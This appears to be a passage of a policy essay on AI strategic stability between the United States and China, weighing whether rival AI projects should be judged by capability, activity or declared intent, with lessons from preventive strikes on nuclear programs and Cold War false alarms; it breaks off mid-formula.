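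Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also start from the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it.

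Mazarr recommends that the United States learn about Chinese AI programs and hide and disperse its own infrastructure, but it could not learn much if China hid and dispersed its infrastructure too. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would make panic more likely.

The transition could also be dangerous. A finished underground site might discourage attack, but during the years of construction a rival would see that it was losing its chance to strike. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes are meant to cover such periods, although the essay concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

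### How suddenly could an advantage arrive?

Hendrycks and colleagues think fully automated research could produce superintelligence quickly enough to give one state a monopoly on power, perhaps permanently. They calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If a rival's project moved that fast, a six-month delay in breaching its security would allow it five years of progress at the old pace. The ability to retaliate might be worth little by then, since the rival's AI could have found a way to block it. A state that believes this has good reason to fear a rival's security hardening, even if the rival has no hostile plans.

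Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. New discoveries would still need testing and new weapons would still need factories, so many advantages would take years to have practical effects. No single moment would let one state dominate the rest. At the doubled pace that METR found in 2026, a six-month delay would harm other states far less, and they could leave a hardened project alone.

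Frelinger and Mueller focus on the expectation of a sudden, lasting advantage, which they think drives an all-out race. They don't tie their strategy to one forecast, but their plan to counter an adversary's new weapons would work best if the advantage arrived gradually, because developing countermeasures takes time.

Mazarr acknowledges that leaders act on what they believe about the pace of AI, and that the discovery of a single decisive threshold could change their minds. Mazarr finds that Chinese experts so far mostly expect a gradual competition in which widespread use of AI matters as much as the best model. If they came to expect a sudden breakthrough, American security hardening could help provoke the Chinese attack it was meant to discourage.

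## Triggers set on what leaders declare or intend

Fortified data centers alarm rivals mostly because they suggest what their owner is planning. A government could set its trigger on the plan itself, but it would need a way to learn what the plan is. It could look to declared intent, which is what leaders say and publish in speeches, national strategies and budgets, or to inferred intent, which is what foreign analysts conclude those leaders really want.

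Declared intent is easy to observe but also easy to fake, because leaders can announce aims they don't hold. Intent inferred from a government's long record of behavior is harder to fake, but it can't be observed directly, and competent analysts with the same evidence may disagree about it. Budgets are the most reliable declarations because somebody eventually has to spend the money, although a government can hide a program under another ministry's name.

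### Cheap talk and costly signals

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Any government can announce an AI program for hospitals, even one that wants AI to disarm its enemies. Cheap talk helps people whose interests agree, such as two drivers settling who goes first. But an aggressive state gains by appearing peaceful, so rivals can learn about a state's intent only from signals that an aggressive state would hesitate to send.

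In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished signals by when the sender incurs a loss. A leader who "sinks costs" incurs it at the time of the signal, whatever happens later, as when a country mobilizes its army. A leader who "ties hands" loses something only by backing out. For example, a president who publicly promises to defend an ally may face angry voters if he or she doesn't send troops.

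A government could sink costs in AI by dismantling a data center as large as Google's in Omaha. The government would lose the billions spent on the center even if it changed its mind the next day. A government could also tie its hands by publicly promising voters and allies that it would not let AI systems run their own research before foreign inspectors were in place. Making the promise would require no immediate spending, but the government could lose an election or an alliance by breaking it.

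Fearon, writing about threats in a crisis, concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though they then find it hard to back down, which makes war more likely. A government that publicly vowed to sabotage a rival's automated research would run the same risk. Other scholars doubt that voters care so much about broken promises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that the public cares more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier threat.

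Large budgets are weaker evidence of intent to build AGI than their size suggests. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $650 billion. The companies could earn much of that back by renting out computers, so a company with no interest in AGI might spend it too.

### What leaders and spies have relied on

If governments followed this theory, they would discount statements that are easy to fake and watch for actions that are hard to fake. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested whether they do. She used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study three periods in which a government had to judge a powerful adversary's long-term aims. She looked at which evidence people cited for their judgments and whether the judgments changed when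 that evidence did.

| Case | Evidence that weighed most with leaders | Evidence that weighed most with intelligence services |
|---|---|---|
| Britain judging Nazi Germany in the 1930s | Neville Chamberlain's meetings with Hitler | German rearmament |
| The Carter administration judging the Soviet Union | Striking Soviet actions, which advisers read differently | The Soviet military buildup |
| The second Reagan administration judging the Soviet Union | Ronald Reagan's talks with Mikhail Gorbachev | Soviet forces and weapons programs |

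Yarhi-Milo calls the pattern selective attention. Leaders gave most weight to vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other leader, and to information that fitted their existing beliefs. They sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services judged intentions by the adversary's weapons, which they had spent years learning to count.

Neither personal impressions nor military capabilities were a reliable guide to intentions. After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain believed he would keep a promise, but six months later German troops marched into Prague. Reagan's trust in Gorbachev turned out much better. American intelligence agencies were slower to see that Soviet aims were changing because they were watching an arsenal that had hardly shrunk. Carter's advisers disagreed about Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa. His national security adviser,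 Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw it as part of a campaign of expansion, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw it as opportunism. Carter's view of the Soviet Union hardened abruptly after it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

A similar split could arise over AI, though three cases can't establish a law and all of them concern armies and missiles. Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The day after the Shenzhen meeting in November, Trump said that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, while China's record of the meeting was short and added little, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. A president could leave such a meeting convinced that Xi did not want a race, while intelligence analysts pointed to rising Chinese chip purchases. Whether China had crossed an intent trigger would then depend on whom the president believed.

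### Who speaks for a state?

The clearest declarations about advanced AI come from companies. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. That date commits the company a little, since investors and journalists will notice if OpenAI misses it, but it does not commit the American government. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both named AGI as their goal, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who was interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026).

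Foreign readers can miss that distinction, as Chinese military researchers did with Google DeepMind. In a June 2026 article for China-US Focus, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying inferred from a series of federal documents that the United States had a strategy to lead in AGI. One was a 2019 executive order whose title refers to leadership in "artificial intelligence", a much broader field than AGI. Lu also described Stargate, a plan for enormous data centers, as the cornerstone of an executive order from January 2025. President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, which is a private venture. But Trump hosted the announcement at the White House, which makes the mistake understandable.

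American officials make large claims of their own. The administration named its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In Thompson's article, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recounts Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that losing AI to China would be the end, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Bessent was describing a fear, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington expects to gain the same power if it wins. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* (2025) quotes Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University, who told a panel that Xi, listening to some American laboratories, ought to find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable", and asked why this had not already destabilized relations.

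Outsiders' ideas sometimes become policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites reporting that traces the 2022 controls on chip exports to China back to a small group of people who had worked at a Washington research center and the White House science office. Someone reading that center's papers a few years earlier might have had useful warning, but it is hard to know in advance which of Washington's many research centers will influence policy.

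China presents the opposite problem, because its Communist Party has far more control over companies and outsiders may take whatever a founder says as state policy. According to Thompson, a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. Liang wasn't trying to mislead Washington, which makes his remarks more credible than a speech. But founders also have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors, and the transcript doesn't show what Xi intends.

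### Does China want AGI?

CNAS took up this question in *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the two countries would behave. He does not forecast when AGI will arrive.

Stokes considers four interpretations of what is happening in China and finds a "messy and still-developing mix" that no single one explains. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's, and it may never do so.

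Other analysts have reached opposite conclusions from much the same official record. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that AGI has become a critical objective of Chinese state planning, and cites a 2017 plan that mentions "general artificial intelligence" models and theory as an early sign. The Chinese adjective translated as "general" can also mean "general-purpose", which describes far less ambitious systems. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

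Chinese robotics shows how the same activity can serve different aims. China's current five-year plan mentions embodied AI, or AI built into machines such as robots and self-driving cars. American Affairs describes one school of Chinese thought that sees embodied AI as the best path to AGI, and another, perhaps more influential in practice, that treats AI like electricity. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* finds that China supports the technology both for commercial reasons and as a route to AGI. Even a complete list of Chinese robot factories would therefore not show what the government wants from them.

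A trigger such as "China has decided to pursue AGI" would be a poor choice in these conditions. Stokes's advice depends much less on knowing whether China has made that decision. He recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and hold an exercise to rehearse deciding whether to intervene. He also recommends preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with allies and Beijing. Like Wildeford and Delaney, Stokes doubts that winning the race would automatically bring dominance.

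*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of similar exercises run by RAND, in which participants face an AI crisis and a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion. Rehearsal could show officials which facts they would want before ordering sabotage, while there is still time to collect them. At an online event in early September, Stokes urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures.

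### One report, read in China

Stokes wanted officials to consider measures ranging from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the report's observation that conventional bombs can destroy data centers. Stokes also acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war.

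Chinese commentators described the report in increasingly hostile terms, and came to present its recommendation to rehearse a decision as a recommendation to attack. *"Utterly Reckless"* (2026), from the nationalist Shanghai news site Guancha, said the report publicly discussed strikes, although the article's headline said the think tank had proposed them. Kankan News's *Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026) also called it a proposal and said it exposed America's "black hand". Hu (2026), in *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Hit Back at Its Homeland*, accused CNAS of openly advocating strikes.

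Hu Xijin is a former editor of the state-run *Global Times* with a large online following. He bases his argument on who Stokes is. Stokes has served in the White House and could return to government, and Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later ran Indo-Pacific policy there. Hu therefore treats the paper as expressing the views of a circle that would do anything to preserve American dominance, and cites American pressure on Venezuela and Panama as evidence. Guancha, more cautiously, conceded that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but concluded that such threats still reveal a dangerous intention to militarize technology.

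The paper is weak evidence of American aims. It shows that someone close to American policymaking takes strikes seriously enough to want them studied, but Washington has so many think tanks that one of them would probably have published this idea whatever the government wanted. Both Chinese articles also quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called striking data centers over their possible future use the height of recklessness. Hu mentioned the objection and still considered Stokes the better guide to American aims.

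An American analyst could make the same mistake with Hu. Hu wrote that China should treat any strike on its data centers as a declaration of war, hit targets in the United States in return, and have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible. The essay presents these measures as a way to prevent war by making an attack unthinkable. An analyst who read it as uncharitably as Hu read Stokes would take it as evidence that China wants a pretext for a nuclear buildup.

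The exchange took place while the two governments were preparing for formal talks on AI safety, as I-Media's *US Think Tank Lists "Bombing Chinese AI Data Centers" as an Option* (2026) notes. Under an intent trigger, each side would have had to decide whether the talks or the essays were better evidence of what the other wanted.

### Learning to keep quiet

If declarations could provoke sabotage, leaders would stop making them. A government could drop the word "superintelligence" from its plans, move the money to a budget line for scientific computing, and continue as before. This would take almost no effort, whereas a state avoiding a trigger based on chips would have to hide its chips or do without them.

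Ambiguous wording would also cause false alarms. If a foreign government's trigger were an American commitment to superintelligence, it would have to decide whether a Trump speech about "super intelligence" meant machines that surpass humanity or just better government software.

Silence would also remove a source of warning. Leaders sometimes mean what they say. Hitler had published a demand for territory in the east more than a decade before he met Chamberlain. Much of what outsiders know about Chinese ambitions in AI comes from open discussion. According to jacquesthibs, the company Zhipu has said it wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". A foreign agency can use both statements to decide where to look, though neither proves that the work is going well.

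Statements of concern might disappear along with statements of ambition. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. A foreign government looking for partners in restraint would want more such articles, but Chinese editors would be less likely to print them if Washington treated any official interest in an intelligence explosion as a sign that China was about to cause one.

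### Pledges of restraint

Leaders can also use declarations to reassure. A government might pledge not to seek dominance through AI, or not to attack other countries' AI projects, as Mazarr's plan would have the United States and China do. Other countries have little reason to believe either pledge unless breaking it would harm the government that made it.

Suppose a government values dominance at 100, on an arbitrary scale, and would lose 30 in trade and alliances if it broke its pledge and failed. If it succeeded, nobody could punish it. Breaking the pledge pays if the chance of success, *p*, satisfies:

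100*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 0

This holds once *p* passes 30/130, or about 23 percent. Raising the penalty to 100 moves the threshold to 50 percent. A heavier penalty therefore makes the pledge last longer, but it doesn't remove the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

A pledge needs safeguards already in place if it is to stay believable as a project nears success. The pledging state could limit its chips, let inspectors check for fully automated research, or build a restriction into its models, as Delaney suggests. China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first had comparable support. For decades, China was thought to store most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so a surprise attack would have required visible preparation. Foreign governments that put little trust in the promise could still take some reassurance from the storage. Keeping warheads ready to use,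 as Hu calls for, would reassure them less.

A promise not to attack is easier to check, because bombing a data center would visibly break it. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The United States and China could exchange lists of data centers. Covert sabotage would be harder to check for, because a state could corrupt a rival's training run and blame a software fault. A state that promised never to attack also could no longer deter anyone by threatening sabotage, so it would have to either give up on MAIM or write in an exception for certain projects, and that exception would need its own trigger.

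### Why not leave intent out?

The best argument for considering intent is that capability alone doesn't distinguish friends from enemies. If Britain and China each built a model that could disable a power grid, a United States that looked only at capability would have to threaten both. It would misjudge Britain as a threat and strain an alliance that helps it watch China.

Judgments about allies also rest on much better evidence than speeches. Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles from a shared stockpile, American forces use bases on British soil, and the two countries have exchanged intelligence for about eighty years. These ties have built up under many governments, and they are costly signals in Fearon's sense because a country that secretly hoped to dominate the United States would be much less willing to accept them. A British laboratory could still have an accident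 that Washington would want to prevent, but inspections and direct talks would be more suitable than sabotage.

No comparable record exists between the United States and China, and each side is tempted to infer the other's intent from its political system. Anthropic has argued that the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI is among the greatest threats to a good outcome, partly because powerful AI could automate repression. Hu attributes American military risk-taking to the nature of imperialism. Both arguments may have some merit, but under either one the rival can do little to change how its intent is judged.

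## What preventive strikes and false warnings have shown

Governments have been deciding what should trigger an attack on a nuclear program since the Second World War. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear development. There are few nuclear cases, and Israel carried out many of the attacks, but historians can now often compare what the attacker believed with what was true.

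### Which nuclear programs states attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then tested which features of the two countries predicted these cases.

The number of attacks depends on what counts as one. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen since 1941, mostly during wars that had already begun. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* also includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and operations against nuclear-armed states, and finds seventy between 1940 and 2023. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) identifies only two peacetime airstrikes, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria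 in 2007.

In the 2010 study, states were more likely to attack or consider attacking a country if they had already fought it, if it was highly autocratic, or if its foreign policy diverged from theirs. The estimated effect of earlier fighting was 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95 percent range of about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

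A country's past wars and system of government are evidence about its intent. A country needed a nuclear program to become a target, but its relations with the attacker also affected whether it became one. Fuhrmann notes that Israel left Algeria's reactors alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war, and that an American attack on Britain's program in the early 1950s would have been unthinkable.

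These signs of hostile intent can mislead. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed Communist China would behave more aggressively, and considered sabotage and even tactical nuclear weapons to stop its program. The United States did neither. China tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one. Fuhrmann and Kreps think such fears about autocracies are generally overblown.

### Iraq's reactor, 1981

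On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel gave its reasons the next day in a UN Security Council document, *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). It claimed that the reactor could produce atomic bombs (capability) and that Saddam Hussein had named Israel as the target (declared intent).

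Neither claim explains why Israel attacked in June. The government expected the reactor to start in early July or early September, and bombing it after that would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel therefore attacked before the reactor started, even though Iraq might have been years away from a bomb. A rival watching a developer bury its data center would face a similar deadline.

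Experts disagreed widely about how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collects their estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The times in the last column are based on the roughly 5 kilograms that the most compact bomb design needs.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
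| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

All these times assume that nobody stopped Iraq, but French technicians worked at the site continuously and international inspectors visited regularly. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive uranium rods. It would also have used extra fuel. France supplied that fuel, so it would have noticed and could have cut Iraq off.

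Israel's evidence looked weaker after the raid. Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced that the bombs had also destroyed a secret weapons chamber 132 feet under the reactor, then changed the depth to 13.2 feet the next day. According to Time's *Attack*, the reactor's French designers and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, denied that any such chamber existed. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), citing declassified papers, reports that American officials found no evidence of it either.

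Begin was closer to the truth about Saddam's hostility, though he was probably wrong about how Saddam meant to use the bomb. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam did want nuclear weapons for offensive purposes. He hoped they would cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, so Arab armies could fight a long conventional war for the territory Israel had occupied in 1967.

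### Did the strike make things worse?

By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear program grew from about 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disguise and disperse their buildings. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors would confirm the destruction of the reactor while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

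Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* goes further, concluding from newer Iraqi sources that the strike triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. Reiter cites a December 1979 order from Saddam to build a bomb, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute.

The best defense of the raid is that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium, which proved harder than the plutonium route. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapon a decade later anyway. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called the raid a significant setback that probably did not change Iraq's long-range ambitions.

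Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, which led to the Gulf War, also makes the raid harder to judge. Without that war, the larger program might have succeeded, and the raid would then look like a disaster. Israel did gain some time, and France refused to rebuild the reactor. But the raid also replaced a site full of foreign technicians with a program that outsiders could not see.

Israel's 2007 raid on Syria shows that allies can disagree about whether to attack the same site. American intelligence agencies were confident that the site at al-Kibar was a nuclear reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium. President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb it. Israel considered the reactor enough reason to attack and destroyed it that September.

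### Iraq, 2003

By 2003, the United States was judging Iraq mainly by its past actions and by what Saddam Hussein seemed to want. He had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a nuclear program and obstructed inspectors. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

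The signs of current activity were weak. Most agencies thought that aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but specialists at the Energy Department thought they were for artillery rockets. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the IAEA's director told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program.

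The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had left some doubt about whether Iraq had such weapons because he feared Iran. The estimate was therefore badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, though partly right about Saddam's intent.

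In 2005, a presidential commission on the failure of prewar intelligence about Iraq found that analysts had assumed Iraq was hiding weapons. When they found little evidence, they took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well. Iraq could not easily prove otherwise because it had destroyed many of its weapons in secret and kept poor records. A government accused of training a forbidden AI model could have the same difficulty proving that it had deleted the model.

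### Iran before 2025

Iran is the most useful case because foreign governments argued for two decades about its capability, activity and intent. Its capability to make a bomb depended mostly on enriched uranium. The suspected activity was weapon design, such as work on explosives to set off a nuclear core. The dispute about intent was over whether the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had decided to build a bomb.

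Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations usually need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms, of which 7 are uranium-235, and loses none of those 7:

| Enrichment level | Atoms left | Other atoms removed since the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 175 | 825 |
| 20% | 35 | 140 |
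| 60% | 12 | 23 |
| 90% | 8 | 4 |

Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade, which is why other governments watched both the level of enrichment and the size of the stockpile.

In 2005, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a new estimate in December 2007, they concluded, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003. They defined the program as weapon design and secret work on uranium, and excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants. They said they did not know whether Iran then intended to build a bomb, but thought it would probably be able to enrich enough uranium for one between 2010 and 2015.

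The answer therefore depended on which trigger was used. Iran's capability was growing, its weapon-design activity had apparently stopped, and its intent was unknown. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush wrote that the estimate left him unable to use military force, because he could not explain attacking a country that his own agencies said had no active weapons program. Israeli officials gave more weight to Iran's enrichment and were not reassured.

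In September 2012, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line near the top of a drawing of a bomb at the UN General Assembly. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough uranium enriched to 20 percent to make one bomb after further enrichment, and he expected Iran to reach that point by the following summer. Analysts put the amount at around 240 kilograms of uranium gas. This was an unusually clear capability trigger, and IAEA inspectors could measure how close Iran was to it.

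Iran stayed below the line by converting much of its 20 percent enriched uranium gas into oxide for reactor fuel. By November 2013, it had produced about 410 kilograms of the gas but held only about 196. It also increased its installed centrifuges from more than 11,000 to about 19,000, which would have let it cross the line faster later. An interim agreement that month stopped enrichment to 20 percent.

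Israel did not attack, but the red line may not have been the reason. The Obama administration opposed an Israeli strike and was negotiating with Iran. Iran also needed fuel for a research reactor, so it might have converted some of the gas anyway. The episode does show that a measurable line can give a rival a way to keep expanding its program without provoking an attack.

The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stockpile to 300 kilograms. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran then accelerated its program, which Horschig links to that decision. Sabotage had a similar effect. In April 2021, an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced it would enrich to 60 percent.

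### The strikes on Iran

On June 13, 2025, Israel launched a large air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders. The United States bombed three of the sites on June 22 in Operation Midnight Hammer. The evidence available just before the attack looked like this:

| Kind of trigger | Evidence in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Capability | Iran had about 440 kg of uranium at 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further |
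| Activity | Israel said Iran had recently taken steps toward making a weapon; the IAEA's director said he had no proof of a systematic effort |
| Intent | In March, US intelligence had told Congress that Khamenei had not authorized a weapon |

The capability could be measured, and nobody seriously disputed it. The intelligence about activity and intent came from secret sources, and governments disagreed about it. When a reporter reminded Trump of his intelligence chief's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said.

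Iran was attacked even though it had stopped short of the line that American presidents had stated most often, that it must never have a nuclear weapon. Israel had a stricter line, and by 2025 the Trump administration was demanding an end to all enrichment. A country that faces two deterrers is safe only if it stays within the stricter one's line, and a line it has respected for years may change.

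By May 2022, Iran had 43 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb after further enrichment. This stockpile was more advanced than the one Netanyahu had warned about in 2012, but Israel did not begin its air campaign until 2025. By then, Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Opportunity seems to have affected the timing at least as much as Iran crossing any threshold.

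The attack also fits the findings of Fuhrmann and Kreps, although it went against their forecast. They wrote in 2012 that a strike on Iran was less likely than the media implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. In April 2024, the two countries fired directly on each other's territory for the first time, and they did so again in October. The attack on the nuclear sites followed eight months later.

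After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer verify where Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent was. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 International Security policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, had warned that strikes could lead a country to hide its program. It also warned that a country such as Iran, which could enrich uranium but whose leaders had not agreed to build a bomb, might respond to an attack by building one.

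The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026. That war was about more than uranium, so it is weaker evidence about any single trigger. But the earlier bombing had already badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants, so losing much of its capability had not protected Iran from attack. The Soufan Center (2025) had warned that Midnight Hammer might set a precedent that nuclear-armed powers could use to justify preventive strikes.

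### RYAN and Able Archer

In 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence operation called RYAN, named from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Soviet officers abroad were to watch for activities that might show NATO had decided to strike first.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published some of the instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. In February 1983, Moscow sent the London office a list of twenty tasks. Officers were to count lighted windows and parked cars at government buildings, watch for unusual slaughter of cattle, and report changes in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid.

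Each item had some logic, because a government expecting nuclear war might work late and stock up on food and blood. But officials also work late during budget disputes. According to Gordievsky, many officers did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. Their superiors could then mistake the number of reports for evidence of danger.

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced the move from conventional to nuclear war. It included new message formats and periods of radio silence. Such an exercise is a hard test for an activity trigger because it deliberately imitates preparation for an attack. It also came at a tense time, after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September and just before new American missiles were due to arrive in West Germany.

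Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland did respond by raising their readiness, according to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews American intelligence. The board concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the Soviet activity and advised against raising the American alert. If he had advised raising it, each side might have taken the other's precautions as confirmation of its fears, as in a security dilemma.

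The historian Simon Miles disagrees that the world came close to war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to argue that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983 and that Soviet commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise. They had watched earlier versions of it and had good sources inside NATO, including the East German spy Rainer Rupp. In his view, Western writers have relied too heavily on Gordievsky and mistaken ordinary Soviet caution for panic.

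Miles makes a good case that Soviet leaders were not about to launch their missiles, but the military response is harder to dismiss. Perroots wrote in a memorandum, which the State Department published in 2021, that the Soviet alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Local commanders could have prepared for nuclear war even if leaders in Moscow did not expect one.

If the danger was real, a checklist of ambiguous activities helped create it. If Miles is right, the checklist did little harm because spies had direct access to NATO's plans. On either view, a state counting guards and cooling units at a rival's data center would also need a comparable source inside the project.

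### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, measure its enrichment level, and store it in a sealed container whose seal they can check later. The amount needed for a bomb has changed little in decades, so a limit on uranium can stand for years, unlike a threshold on training compute. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. But Iran could move its uranium by truck and store it in a tunnel, whereas a large data center stays in view.

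Weapons work is also somewhat easier to separate from civilian work in the nuclear field than with general-purpose AI models. Power stations have no use for uranium enriched to 60 percent. But the separation is incomplete. Fuhrmann points out that India used a civilian research reactor for its 1974 nuclear test and that France made plutonium for weapons in civilian power plants. Governments gave estimates of Osirak's plutonium that differed by a factor of eight, and they would probably disagree even more about what an untested AI model could do.

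The balance of power between the United States and China would also be different, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Israel was much stronger in the air than Iraq, Syria or Iran, none of which could retaliate that way. The Soviet Union considered bombing China's nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, five years after China's first test, but held back. Covert action against nuclear-armed states has been less rare. Horschig cites the alleged American sabotage of North Korean missile tests, which resembles the first steps of MAIM's escalation ladder more closely than the airstrikes do.

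## False alarms, missed warnings and combined triggers

The leaders who ordered the attack on Osirak in 1981 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 relied on evidence that could have been wrong. A government that sets a trigger on a rival's AI project will have to do the same. It may attack a harmless project (a false alarm) or hold back from attacking a dangerous one (a missed warning). Better evidence makes both mistakes less likely, but without it, a government can usually reduce the risk of one only by increasing the risk of the other.

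### How sure does a government have to be?

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival's project is a real threat. Let *C* be the cost of attacking a harmless project, including retaliation, lost trade and damaged alliances. Let *B* be the net loss that an attack would avert if the threat were real. On average, attacking is better than doing nothing if:

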